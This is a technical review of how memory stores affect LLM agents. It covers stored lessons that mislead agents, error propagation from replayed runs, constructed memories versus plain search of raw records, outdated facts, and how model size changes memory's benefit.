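In 184 of the 355 failures (52%), the agent had followed a stored item. Even a sound item can do harm outside its scope, as happened in one AppWorld task. A contact called Ronald had asked the agent by text to place an Amazon order and request the money on Venmo. The agent did both, then followed a ReasoningBank item about answering people who ask for information by text, and texted Ronald a confirmation. This changed the phone's records, which the task's automatic check did not allow, so the run failed.

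In one case from the retail test, the agent misused a stored lesson that a customer may change the products in a pending order only once. It wrongly inferred that it could change the address several times, and the second address change caused the database check to fail. In another AppWorld task, the agent had to add all the user's friends and coworkers on Venmo. It followed an ExpeL rule about searching the phone's contacts but neglected another about reading every page of a list. The search returned only five of the six friends, so the agent never added the sixth.

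Wrong items caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of AWM's 68. Both methods learned only from successful runs in this test, so the difference probably comes from what they store. AWM's workflows are mostly records of steps that worked, while ExpeL's rules are general claims about why steps worked.

### The lamp rule

In the clearest example of a wrong stored lesson, an ALFWorld agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. According to an ExpeL rule, such a task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was at the lamp's location, "either on the surface or in your hand". The agent turned on the lamp with the vase on the desk beside it and declared the task done. But ALFWorld requires the agent to hold the object, so the run failed. Lee and colleagues had added a command for ending an episode early, so the agent could not correct its mistake.

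ExpeL wrote the rule from several successful runs, but one of them contradicts it. In that run, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it, but the episode continued until turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil.

The root cause is that the program labels each run only as a success or failure, which doesn't identify the actions that mattered. An eight-step run has 256 possible sets of necessary steps, and a success label rules out none of them, because the agent carried out all eight steps. A second successful run that skipped one of the steps would rule out half. Without such a comparison, the model's lesson is a guess about which steps mattered.

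Lessons from failed runs require even more guessing, because the label doesn't show whether the plan was bad or the agent carried out a good plan badly. In one PlanCraft case, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. Failed runs are still worth keeping, because in PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs alone gave better scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both worked best.

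### What the rerun figure implies

With WikiTrace, the agent failed on 4.5% of the tasks it solves without memory. This regression rate was 6.5% when the agent had the same lessons without their sources. Both rates are below the 9.7% that Lee and colleagues measured when they reran the agent without memory.

A new failure is therefore weak evidence against memory. In both versions, the lessons must have prevented more chance failures than they caused. WikiTrace was the only method whose 95% interval for Regression lay entirely below the rerun's. For ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank, Regression was similar to the rerun's or higher.

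Individual lessons can still do harm, as the lamp rule did. But the 52% figure needs its own control, because an agent with lessons in its prompt may mention one shortly before making an unrelated mistake. Lee and colleagues warn that the judge's labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may not have produced the outcome. Giving the judge some failed reruns along with a store that the agent never saw would show how often the judge blames an item that could not have caused the failure.

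### Checking a lesson against its source

WikiTrace tries to fix this by keeping the evidence behind each lesson. For each training run, a model writes a diagnosis of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons. Each lesson states what to do and when it applies, and links to the diagnosis and the full transcript. The program never merges or deletes lessons. At the start of a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

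Wrong and out-of-scope items, the faults the links were meant to fix, caused 26 failures with the lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace. The links did not help when the agent misused an item or missed a better one. Failures from misuse rose from two to six, and failures from missing a better item fell only from ten to nine. These counts are small, but a link is unlikely to stop an agent from misreading a correct lesson.

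In the three text worlds, the agent opened past runs in 22% of its attempts at easy tasks and 44% of its attempts at hard ones. When it opened them after something had gone wrong, its score was 10.4 points higher than with the lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. These figures suggest that a developer should prompt the agent to check past runs after an action fails rather than at every step. However, the agent chose when to look, so looking may not have caused the improvement.

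WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone. With GLM-5.3-flash on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, it averaged 92.7, compared with 90.9 for the lessons alone and 71.2 for no memory, so the links added less than two points. WikiTrace also puts every lesson in the prompt, which would stop working once the store grew too large.

### Lessons that the agent ignores

An agent can also fail to use its lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering the stored text and checking whether the agent's success rate changed. They emptied the records of past runs, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with runs from unrelated tasks. They also emptied or corrupted the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols.

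Changing the past runs affected performance far more than changing the lessons. With G-Memory and Qwen3-235B, the agent solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld tasks. Giving it irrelevant example runs reduced this to 47.8%, but replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols reduced it only to 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agent's own past runs lowered the rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the lessons had little or no consistent effect.

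The past runs might have masked the effect of the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. On four WebArena sites, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when they removed the lessons entirely. But it did about as well with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless text as with the real lessons. They conclude that the gain may have come from the mere presence of a block of text, or from its style.

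This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, whose agent gained 7.5 points overall from its lessons, even though following them led to some failures. The kind of lesson may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found many lessons vague, such as advice to refine a search by adding context, while each WikiTrace lesson comes with conditions for its use.

Lessons can also affect an agent's results without changing its success rate, because gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. Zhao and colleagues report WebArena tasks that the agent solved without lessons and failed with them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent followed a stored tip not to open an order whose total was already visible, and its answer failed. Without the tip, it opened the order, found the subtotal and the shipping fee, and gave the right amount.

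They sorted such failures into three groups by symptom:

- The agent drifts from the user's request towards a task that the lesson suggests.
- It relies on a page layout or workflow that doesn't match the current page.
- It stops early because the lesson makes the answer seem obvious.

Drift accounted for 61% to 87% of the failures with two smaller Qwen3 models, depending on the site, and 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini, stopping early was the most common fault on the forum and map sites.

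Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output, and lessons consistently scored low. But they measured this just before the agent's final action, when the current transcript matters most, so a lesson that shaped an early decision could still score low. They recommend making lessons more specific and supplying them only when the agent needs them, but they did not test either change.

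### Copying past runs, including their mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. Following a raw run closely helps when the run is correct, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the program then saves the result, the error can spread to later tasks.

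They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. The table gives success rates in percent for four rules for what to add to memory.

| Runs added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
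| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agent in the row with no additions still used its starting examples, so that row is not a no-memory baseline. The table shows that adding every run is worse than keeping a small, clean store, but not that it is worse than having no store.

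A simple model shows how the errors spread. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p after reading a correct run and q after reading a wrong one, and the program saves every result. If x is the share of correct runs in the store and each is equally likely to come up, new runs are correct at the rate xp + (1 − x)q. The share settles where that rate equals x:

x = q / (1 − p + q)

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it retrieves a correct run and 30% of the time when it retrieves a wrong one. If it saves every run, a store that starts with only correct runs eventually becomes 25% wrong, and the success rate falls from 90% to 75%. Saving only correct runs would keep the success rate at 90%.

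Even a poor filter can help. On the hospital tasks, the language model approved about 1,780 of 2,392 runs for storage, but the agent got only about 750 right, so more than half of the approved runs must have been wrong. The agent still did more than twice as well as when it stored everything. On the driving tasks, however, the agent with the same kind of filter did worse than the one that added nothing to its memory.

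Some stored runs are poor guides even though they look correct and closely match the new task. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. The symptom is a record that the program retrieves often but that rarely leads to success. Their repair deletes record i once the program has retrieved it more than n times and its average result is too low:

(1/fᵢ) Σ Φ ≤ β

Here fᵢ is the number of retrievals, Φ is the evaluator's score for each task that used the record, and β is the threshold. When the evaluator had the correct answers, this deletion raised the success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving, and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the evaluator was a language model, the rate on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it misjudged good records, which were then deleted.

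In the version published in July 2026, Xiong and colleagues describe evaluations of later tasks as free quality labels for stored runs, but the labels are free only if someone already evaluates those tasks reliably.

### Stores that keep growing

Lessons can also do harm as they accumulate. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol a stream of 450 software tasks. At intervals, they froze its stored lessons and tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen tasks. Two memory methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, helped at first, but both eventually did worse than no memory on both sets, even though the agent had already learned from the first 50 tasks.

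After 400 tasks, AWM held 270 entries, ReasoningBank held 665, and Song and colleagues' own system, Hippo, held 83. Hippo solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either of the others on each set. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries keep useful ones from being retrieved and that the program keeps retrieving flawed lessons, but they did not test these explanations separately, and the experiment used only one task order. A developer can check for the same decline by regularly rerunning a fixed set of tasks with and without the store.

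Hippo addresses the one-label problem by having the agent attempt each task eight times. A judge marks each attempt as a failure, a genuine success or a fluke, meaning a correct result that the agent's work doesn't support. The model then compares the attempts, writes one lesson and specifies when it applies. If the lesson conflicts with an old one, the program can replace the old one. Song and colleagues tested these choices on WebArena, where the agent without memory succeeded 64.2% of the time.

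| How the model writes lessons | How the program updates the store | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From each attempt separately | Only adds entries | 61.3 |
| By comparing attempts | Only adds entries | 70.1 |
| By comparing attempts | Rewrites and merges entries | 54.6 |
| By comparing attempts | Adds and deletes whole entries (Hippo) | 72.9 |

Comparing attempts added 8.8 points, the largest gain, and deleting outdated entries added 2.8. Letting the model rewrite old lessons left the agent almost ten points below one with no memory, so regularly rewriting stored lessons can be worse than leaving them alone. Deletion seemed to matter more on the software tasks. After 400 tasks, a version of Hippo that only added entries solved 72% of the first 50 tasks and 66% of the unseen ones, respectively seven and eight fewer tasks than the full version.

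Flukes are a particular danger when the correct answer is that nothing exists. One GitLab task asked for the user's projects with more than 100 stars, and there were none. An early version of Hippo stored a lesson about answering "N/A" in such cases. The agent retrieved it for three related tasks that did have answers, and failed all 24 attempts. Song and colleagues then excluded flukes and hid the answer key from the model that wrote the lessons. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Since they made both changes at once, we can't tell which fixed the problem. In a separate test, replacing the judge with plain success labels lowered success by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the site.

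Hippo tries to keep lessons within their scope by retrieving five candidates and letting the agent choose one or none. When the store held a lesson from the same type of task, the agent chose one 75% of the time. When it held none, the agent correctly declined 62% of the time and added an unsuitable lesson to the prompt the other 38%. A plain similarity search always returned a lesson, even when none was suitable.

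Hippo's WebArena gains also depended on a judge that saw the reference answers, which may not be available to a deployed agent. Information from those answers could reach the lessons. In one case, the judge's diagnoses of eight failed attempts led to a lesson about including a share of the shipping fee in spending totals. On a later task, the agent answered $260.69 in all eight attempts without memory and the expected $265.69 in all eight with the lesson. AWM and ReasoningBank had the same answers available, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair, but the size of the gain may not carry over to real use. The SWE-bench Verified result is more convincing in this respect, because Hippo raised the success rate from 81.5% to 88.5% with a judge that saw neither reference solutions nor official results.

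## Recalling facts: constructed memory or a search of the raw record

Besides lessons about how to work, an agent may need facts from earlier sessions. In one LongMemEval conversation, a user mentions that 500 points earn a $5 discount at a shop called FreshMart, and later asks how big the next discount will be. The agent's program can supply this figure in three ways. It can put the whole record of past conversations in the prompt, search the record and insert the passages that match, or have a model build a memory from the record before anyone asks a question. All three methods need a saved record, so the question is whether building a memory from it is worth the extra work.

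### What a built memory holds

In the original design, from *Mem0* (2025), the model that extracts facts from the conversation also compares each one with the stored facts and can update or delete an old entry.

*A-MEM* (2025) stores linked notes, each with a description, keywords and tags, and adding a note can change older ones, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) explains that the released program calls a model twice for each new item. The first call writes the note, and the second chooses its links and revises neighbouring notes. The program doesn't call a model to find notes later.

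A graph memory stores people, things and events as points, with the relations between them as links. Graphiti, the open-source program behind the memory system Zep, also marks a link as no longer valid when a newer fact contradicts it.

### Eleven built memories against a plain search

Two papers from October 2026 are called Memory Tax but use the term differently. He et al. use it for the questions that only a search of the raw record answers correctly, while Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, uses it for the money spent building a memory that a strong model doesn't need.

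He et al. tested 11 constructed memories with three backbone models. In their version of LongMemEval, each of the 500 questions has its own history of about 115,000 tokens. The task in PersonaMem-v2 is to choose which of four replies suits a user whose preferences are mostly implied. The questions in MINT-Eval cover dialogues, changing states, code commits and Wikipedia revisions, where many similar items are easy to confuse.

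The search combines keyword and embedding methods, and a small model then ranks the passages. In the two-round version, the backbone model checks whether the passages are enough and can search once more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.6 Luna for the baselines and five of the 11 systems.

| | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in the prompt | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
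| Search, one round | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Search, two rounds | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| A-MEM | 84.0 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleMem (dated facts) | 84.0 | 45.1 | 22.9 |
| LightMem (compressed entries) | 77.0 | 45.9 | 25.2 |
| PlugMem (graph) | 70.0 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Mem-T (trained to manage its memory) | 78.0 | 41.0 | 38.4 |

The Luna comparison of searches and built memories covers only 100 LongMemEval questions, so the search's six-point lead over A-MEM and SimpleMem could be chance. The evidence across all models and benchmarks is much stronger. Built memories beat two rounds of search in nine of 99 comparisons, none of them on LongMemEval, and beat one round in 22 of the 99. The second round therefore accounts for part of the search's advantage, and it might help many of the built memories too.

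For the 100 histories, A-MEM used about 175 million tokens, while two rounds of search used 0.65 million. Reading every history once in full would take about 11.5 million. A-MEM then used about 4,400 tokens per question, compared with 6,500 for the search, so it would use fewer tokens overall only after about 830 questions per history.

These results may seem surprising because memory papers rarely include a plain search as a baseline. He and colleagues checked the papers behind the systems they tested and five other influential papers. Leaving aside systems that began as search methods, they found only three papers that reported one.

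### Lost and buried evidence

The benefit counts the questions that only the built memory answers correctly, so its accuracy is:

accuracy of the search + benefit − tax

With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, one round of search scored 77.6% and SimpleMem scored 73.6%. Compared with search, SimpleMem lost 60 answers (a tax of 12.0 points), which implies that it gained 40 (a benefit of 8.0 points).

Constructing memory can lead to both correct and incorrect answers. The Memory-R2 system stored each of a user's house viewings as a separate short fact. All of these facts fit in the prompt, and the model correctly counted four viewings, whereas searching the raw record led to an answer of one. But Memory-R2 also shortened a remark about FreshMart to a "500 points discount offer", leaving out the $5, and the model incorrectly answered $1. PlugMem correctly calculated the average age of a user's family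 from facts in three sessions. For another question, it added the same three weeks twice and stored the wrong conclusion that a festival had taken place six weeks ago.

To measure how much evidence gets lost, the researchers gave the model either the original passages that contained the answer or the corresponding memory entries. Neither version required a search, so the clear gap that several systems showed had to come from building the memory. People also compared 500 original passages with what the systems stored. MemoryOS fully preserved 98.4% of them, PlugMem 79.6%, and Memory-R2 72.6%. In one case, SimpleMem recorded the date a backpack arrived as the date the user started using it.

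Evidence can also remain in memory but become harder to find. LightMem and another system, MAGMA, did almost as well when given the right entries as when given the original passages, but much worse when they had to find those entries themselves. The researchers then repeated each search, removing the entries already found, until all the evidence turned up. The first round generally recovered less of the evidence from the built memories than from the raw record. Some memories had split a statement across several entries, surrounded it with unrelated text, or reworded it so that it no longer matched the question.

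One fix is to search the original record too and rank its passages together with the memory entries. The table shows the effect with Qwen3.6-27B, in percent.

| | LongMemEval, memory alone | LongMemEval, with source | PersonaMem-v2, memory alone | PersonaMem-v2, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 73.6 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| MemoryOS | 73.4 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Mem-T | 75.0 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 49.0 |

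Two rounds of search without a built memory scored 81.4% and 48.7%, so the combination did better in four of the six cases. A developer who builds a memory should therefore keep the raw record and let the agent search it.

### One conversation, three models

Peng ran a much smaller experiment, with 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation and one run per method. The whole conversation fit easily in the prompt. Peng tested both memory methods and coding agents, including the open-source agent Pi. The coding agents received the conversation as a file and searched it with their own tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

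| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in the prompt | 74 | 92 | 95 |
| Keyword search | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| Mem0 | 78 | 80 | 95 |
| Zep | 43 | 51 | 87 |
| Pi | 63 | 91 | 99 |

Mem0 beat the full record only with GPT-4o-mini, and its lead of about six questions could be chance. With every model, building Mem0's store cost more than answering all 152 questions from the full record. Each question was cheaper to answer with Mem0, so the store would pay for itself after 372 to 596 questions, depending on the model.

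Peng then had each model answer from stores that the others had written. On the Zep graph written by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini scored 43% and Opus 5.5 scored 45%. On the graph written by Opus, GPT-4o-mini scored 66% and Opus scored 87%. A stronger model can't recover details that a weaker one left out of the store, so a developer who upgrades the model may have to rebuild the memory, which again requires the raw record.

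With Opus, a strong model, Pi searched the record using its own tools and cost $6.95 for the whole test, less than half the $17.84 cost of the full-record prompt. Pi also scored higher, but this is less meaningful because only the coding agents could read the captions of photos in the conversation. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on photos, Pi scored 100% and the full-record prompt scored 99%.

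### Facts that change

When an address or a preference changes, a memory has to return the latest version. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which tests this ability along with retrieving facts, learning from examples and understanding a whole record.

With GPT-4o-mini, keyword search averaged 60.5% on retrieval, and a prompt holding as much of the record as fit averaged 49.2%. On understanding a whole record, the long prompt scored 46.2% and keyword search 35.6%. Mem0 and Zep did worse than both methods on both abilities. But to save money, the researchers fed Mem0 and Zep text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, while most other methods got blocks of 512 on three of the four retrieval tests. Smaller blocks generally improved retrieval, so this comparison put Mem0 and Zep at a disadvantage.

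EvoMemBench reuses the retrieval and changed-facts tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. In the changed-facts test, the agent reads a long numbered list in which later statements override earlier ones. Some questions need one current fact, and others need several linked facts, such as where a person's spouse died. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results in percent.

| | Events in novels | Past conversations | One document | Several documents | One changed fact | Linked changed facts |
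|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 83.0 | 32.3 | 64.0 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 10.0 |
| Keyword search | 88.8 | 50.3 | 73.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| Embedding search | 83.6 | 21.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| GraphRAG | 74.2 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Mem0 | 79.2 | 52.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| A-MEM | 91.2 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 |

Keyword search, Mem0 and A-MEM helped on most of the first four tests, but every memory method lowered the score on changed facts. Gemini 3 Flash, with the record in its prompt, beat every memory method on all six tests. Mem0 scored 75% on the single-document test, three times its score in MemoryAgentBench, while keyword search scored 73%, compared with 66% in MemoryAgentBench. Mem0's results evidently depend much more on the model and settings than keyword search's do.

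*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) shows why outdated facts cause retrieval errors. Suppose a memory store has one entry that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both entries about equally well. On 468 such facts, an embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Murshed tested several fixes, with the model qwen2.5:14b answering from the top five results.

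| Method | Current version ranked first (%) | Correct answers, no dates (%) | Correct answers, dates shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4 | 55.8 | 95.9 |
| Newer of the top two results first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 95.7 |
| Overwrite old versions | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

Putting the newer result first doubled the ranking score but led to fewer correct answers, because the old version was still in the prompt. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved slightly. Showing the year beside each statement nearly solved the problem for both models, and it takes almost no extra work if the dates are reliable.

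Overwriting works only if the program recognises that two statements concern the same fact. The version in the table looks for full names. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, its ranking score fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. The score for matching by similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%.

Real systems can fail at other points. In a test with 150 facts, Graphiti correctly marked most outdated links as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. Using them raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. Murshed also found that a newer release of Mem0 no longer compares incoming facts with stored ones. Developers should test for these failures by storing a fact, changing it and asking for the current value.

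Outdated entries can make a memory worse than having none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated tasks in which the correct tool for a type of job changed without warning. A memory that only added entries worked well before the change, but after a complete reversal the success rate was 21.0% with that memory and 30.9% with no memory. Fixed programs rather than a language model chose the actions, so the results illustrate how the failure arises but don't estimate how often it would affect a real agent.

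The condition for this failure is simple. Let ξ be the chance of retrieving an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. Memory does harm when:

ξη > b

TEPA, the researchers' own method, withdraws a memory entry once enough new evidence contradicts it, and it succeeded 95.0% of the time after the reversal. But on a stream of changing user preferences, a stricter version of TEPA did no better overall than an agent without memory. In a short MemoryAgentBench test where the new facts were stated outright, overwriting the old value scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA. TEPA is useful mainly when the agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

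Correcting a stored fact may not be enough if the store also contains conclusions drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in the store after the correction and 99.6% once it was removed. A store that saves conclusions should therefore record which facts they came from.

### When building a memory pays

The case for constructed memory is clearest when many people or programs will query the same history. Mem0 recovers its building cost only after several hundred questions, which most private chats won't reach but a shared project record could. Constructed memory should be compared with search, though, and one round of search cost less per question than A-MEM, even excluding the cost of building A-MEM's notes.

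Built memories might also do better than search on very large records. The search method of He and colleagues answered 77.6% of the LongMemEval questions when histories averaged 106,000 tokens, but 64.4% when they averaged about a million. They didn't test the built memories on the longer version, so we don't know whether those would have held up better.

The best evidence for constructing a memory comes from questions that combine many scattered facts. On MINT-Eval with Luna, PlugMem and Mem-T beat two rounds of search by 3.3 and 3.9 points, although using the full record still worked slightly better. Standard benchmarks contain few such questions. On LoCoMo, a crude method that favoured passages containing the question's two rarest words produced correct answers to 58.8% of questions, which leaves little for an elaborate memory to add.

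A constructed memory can also help a model follow a request to forget. One user asked the assistant to forget an interest in science documentaries. A search of the raw record later retrieved both that request and the old reply about documentaries, and the model still recommended one. With MAGMA, which had stored the request as a preference against documentaries, the model chose something else. But MAGMA failed on a similar request about antique maps because its entry repeated the interest the user wanted forgotten.

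### From answering questions to acting

EvoMemBench tests nine methods on both fact recall and tool use within one episode, so its results can be used to check whether memories that answer questions well also help an agent act. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. At 128,000 tokens, it is only 0.2. Recalling facts seems to matter for action mainly when the prompt is short.

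The relation disappears for tool-use tasks where memory carries over from earlier tasks. Across the seven methods tested on both, the correlation is about −0.2. Mem0 answered 75% of the single-document questions and the embedding search 38%, but on the tool tasks the embedding search solved 65.5% and Mem0 53%. The embedding search returns raw past runs, which also beat most distilled memories for tool use in He and colleagues' agent tests. A question-answering score is therefore useful for choosing a memory that has to supply names, dates or preferences, but a memory meant to improve an agent's actions needs to be tested on complete tasks.

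## How the model's size and strength change the answer

Mem0 beat the full record only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three models in Peng's test. The store may have made up for something the model lacked. But Reflexion did not help the small model Starchat-beta, which suggests that a model needs some ability to benefit from stored text. This matters when choosing a backbone model, because a small model with a good store might be a cheap alternative to a large one.

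### Size, strength and three hypotheses

A model's size is its number of parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so comparisons that include those models have to use strength instead, measured here as the agent's success rate without memory. A larger model can be weaker than a smaller one. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, ran several models on AppWorld with the same agent program. Without memory, gpt-oss-120b solved 39.9% of the tasks, while Gemma-4-31B, about a quarter of its size, solved 63%.

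Researchers have proposed three answers to the question of who gains most:

- Substitution: memory supplies what a weak model lacks, so weak models gain most.
- Required ability: a model has to understand a lesson and carry it out, so strong models gain most.
- A peak in the middle: the weakest models can't use memory and the strongest don't need it.

A simple model shows how all three patterns could come from one curve. Memory changes the share of solved tasks by (1 − s) × Gain − s × Regression, where s is the share that the agent solves without it. If Gain and Regression are the same for every model, the benefit shrinks as s rises, which is substitution. Suppose instead that Gain grows with ability, so that Gain = g × s, while Regression stays at r. The change is then:

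s × [g(1 − s) − r]

With g at 0.5 and r at 0.1, memory adds six points for an agent that solves 20% of the tasks, eight points at 40%, six at 60% and nothing at 80%, and it lowers the score by 4.5 points at 90%. Researchers who tested only models between 20% and 40% would see the benefit grow and conclude that memory requires ability, while those who tested only models between 40% and 80% would see it shrink and conclude that memory substitutes for ability. Memory lowers the score when s, the share of tasks the agent solves, is above 1 − r/g, so a store that often misleads the agent starts to do harm at a lower value of s.

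### Can a small model with memory replace a larger one?

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether memory can substitute for model size, using three sizes of the open model Qwen3. Its system, ReMe, has the model attempt each training task eight times, compare its best and worst attempts, and write short lessons that state when they apply. For each new task, the agent receives the five lessons whose conditions fit best. One version freezes the store of lessons before the test. The other keeps adding lessons from successes and deletes any lesson the agent has received at least five times with a success rate of 50% or less.

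The table gives the average success rate per attempt, in percent, over BFCL multi-turn and AppWorld. The last two columns show how many points the updating store adds on each benchmark.

| Backbone model | No memory | Frozen store | Updating store | Gain, BFCL | Gain, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.9 | +4.8 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.6 | 38.6 | 44.7 | +6.3 | +11.8 |
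| Qwen3-32B | 40.9 | 43.8 | 49.1 | +1.6 | +14.8 |

The 8B model with ReMe performed about as well as the 14B model without it. It succeeded on 34.9% of attempts, against 35.6% for the 14B model, and had a 55.0% chance of solving a task at least once in four attempts, against 54.7%. Cao and colleagues say the 8B model outperforms the larger one, but this is true only on the second measure. The 14B model with ReMe beat the plain 32B model on both measures. These gains depended on updating the memory store during the test; with a frozen store, neither smaller model caught up with the next size. The updating version learns which attempts succeeded and retries failed tasks up to three times to find new lessons, so it gets feedback that the plain agent doesn't.

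Adding a good memory store therefore helped roughly as much as moving up one model size. It didn't narrow the gap between the models, because the larger ones gained about as much. The gain grew with size on AppWorld but peaked at 14B on BFCL, so the same experiment provides evidence for two of the hypotheses.

Cao and colleagues also tested six other models on BFCL, including GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7, and memory raised their scores by between 4.3 and 8.8 points. GLM-4.7, the strongest at 68.0% without memory, gained 5.8. Across the six, the correlation between the score without memory and the gain is 0.02, so the 32B model's small gain on BFCL may not be the start of a decline with model strength.

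The best-known evidence for substitution comes from GiG, a planner for simulated kitchens described in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026). GiG turns each observation into a graph of objects and their positions, and a small neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers. At each step, GiG searches a bank of 50 successful runs by Qwen3-235B for the most similar situation. If the match is close enough, GiG shows the model what the earlier agent did next.

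The test has 100 tasks, ten kitchens for each of ten recipes. A harder version adds waiting times, during which an efficient agent would work on something else. The table gives the number of tasks solved in one run of each setting.

| Backbone model | Standard, no bank | Standard, with bank | With waiting, no bank | With waiting, with bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
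| Qwen3-30B | 27 | 42 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 88 | 59 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 90 | 66 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 97 | 72 | 82 |

On the standard tasks, only the two small models clearly had room to improve. Qwen3-30B solved 15 more tasks with the memory bank (95% interval about two to 28, treating the two runs as independent), and Flash-Lite's gain of seven could be due to chance. Even with the bank, Qwen3-30B solved fewer than half as many tasks as Qwen3-235B did without it. The stored runs also covered the same ten recipes as the tasks, so the bank held something close to worked solutions.

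Results on the harder tasks suggest that the strong models gained little on the standard ones because they already solved almost all of them. DeepSeek-R1 failed 41 of the harder tasks, and the bank helped it with 27, more than it helped either small model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 34 tasks and gained nothing, so room for improvement wasn't enough by itself.

### Larger models that gain more

*Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying size while holding strength constant. Its agents operate websites from screenshots. The program compresses each past run into eight vectors, called continuous memory, instead of storing it as text, and inserts the vectors directly into the model's input. Qwen2.5-VL-32B produced the 10,000 stored runs, and the agent receives the ten most relevant. The table gives average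 success rates in percent over nine groups of web tasks, with two text-based methods for comparison.

| Backbone model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank | Continuous memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.4 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.9 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 22.5 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 33.9 |

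Four of the models solve between 20% and 23% of the tasks without memory, although the largest has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. Continuous memory added about five points for the 2B and 4B models and about 11 for the 8B and 32B models. Wu and colleagues explain that a small model often clicks in the wrong place, so it fails even when memory contains the right procedure. AWM and ReasoningBank also helped the 32B model more than the other three.

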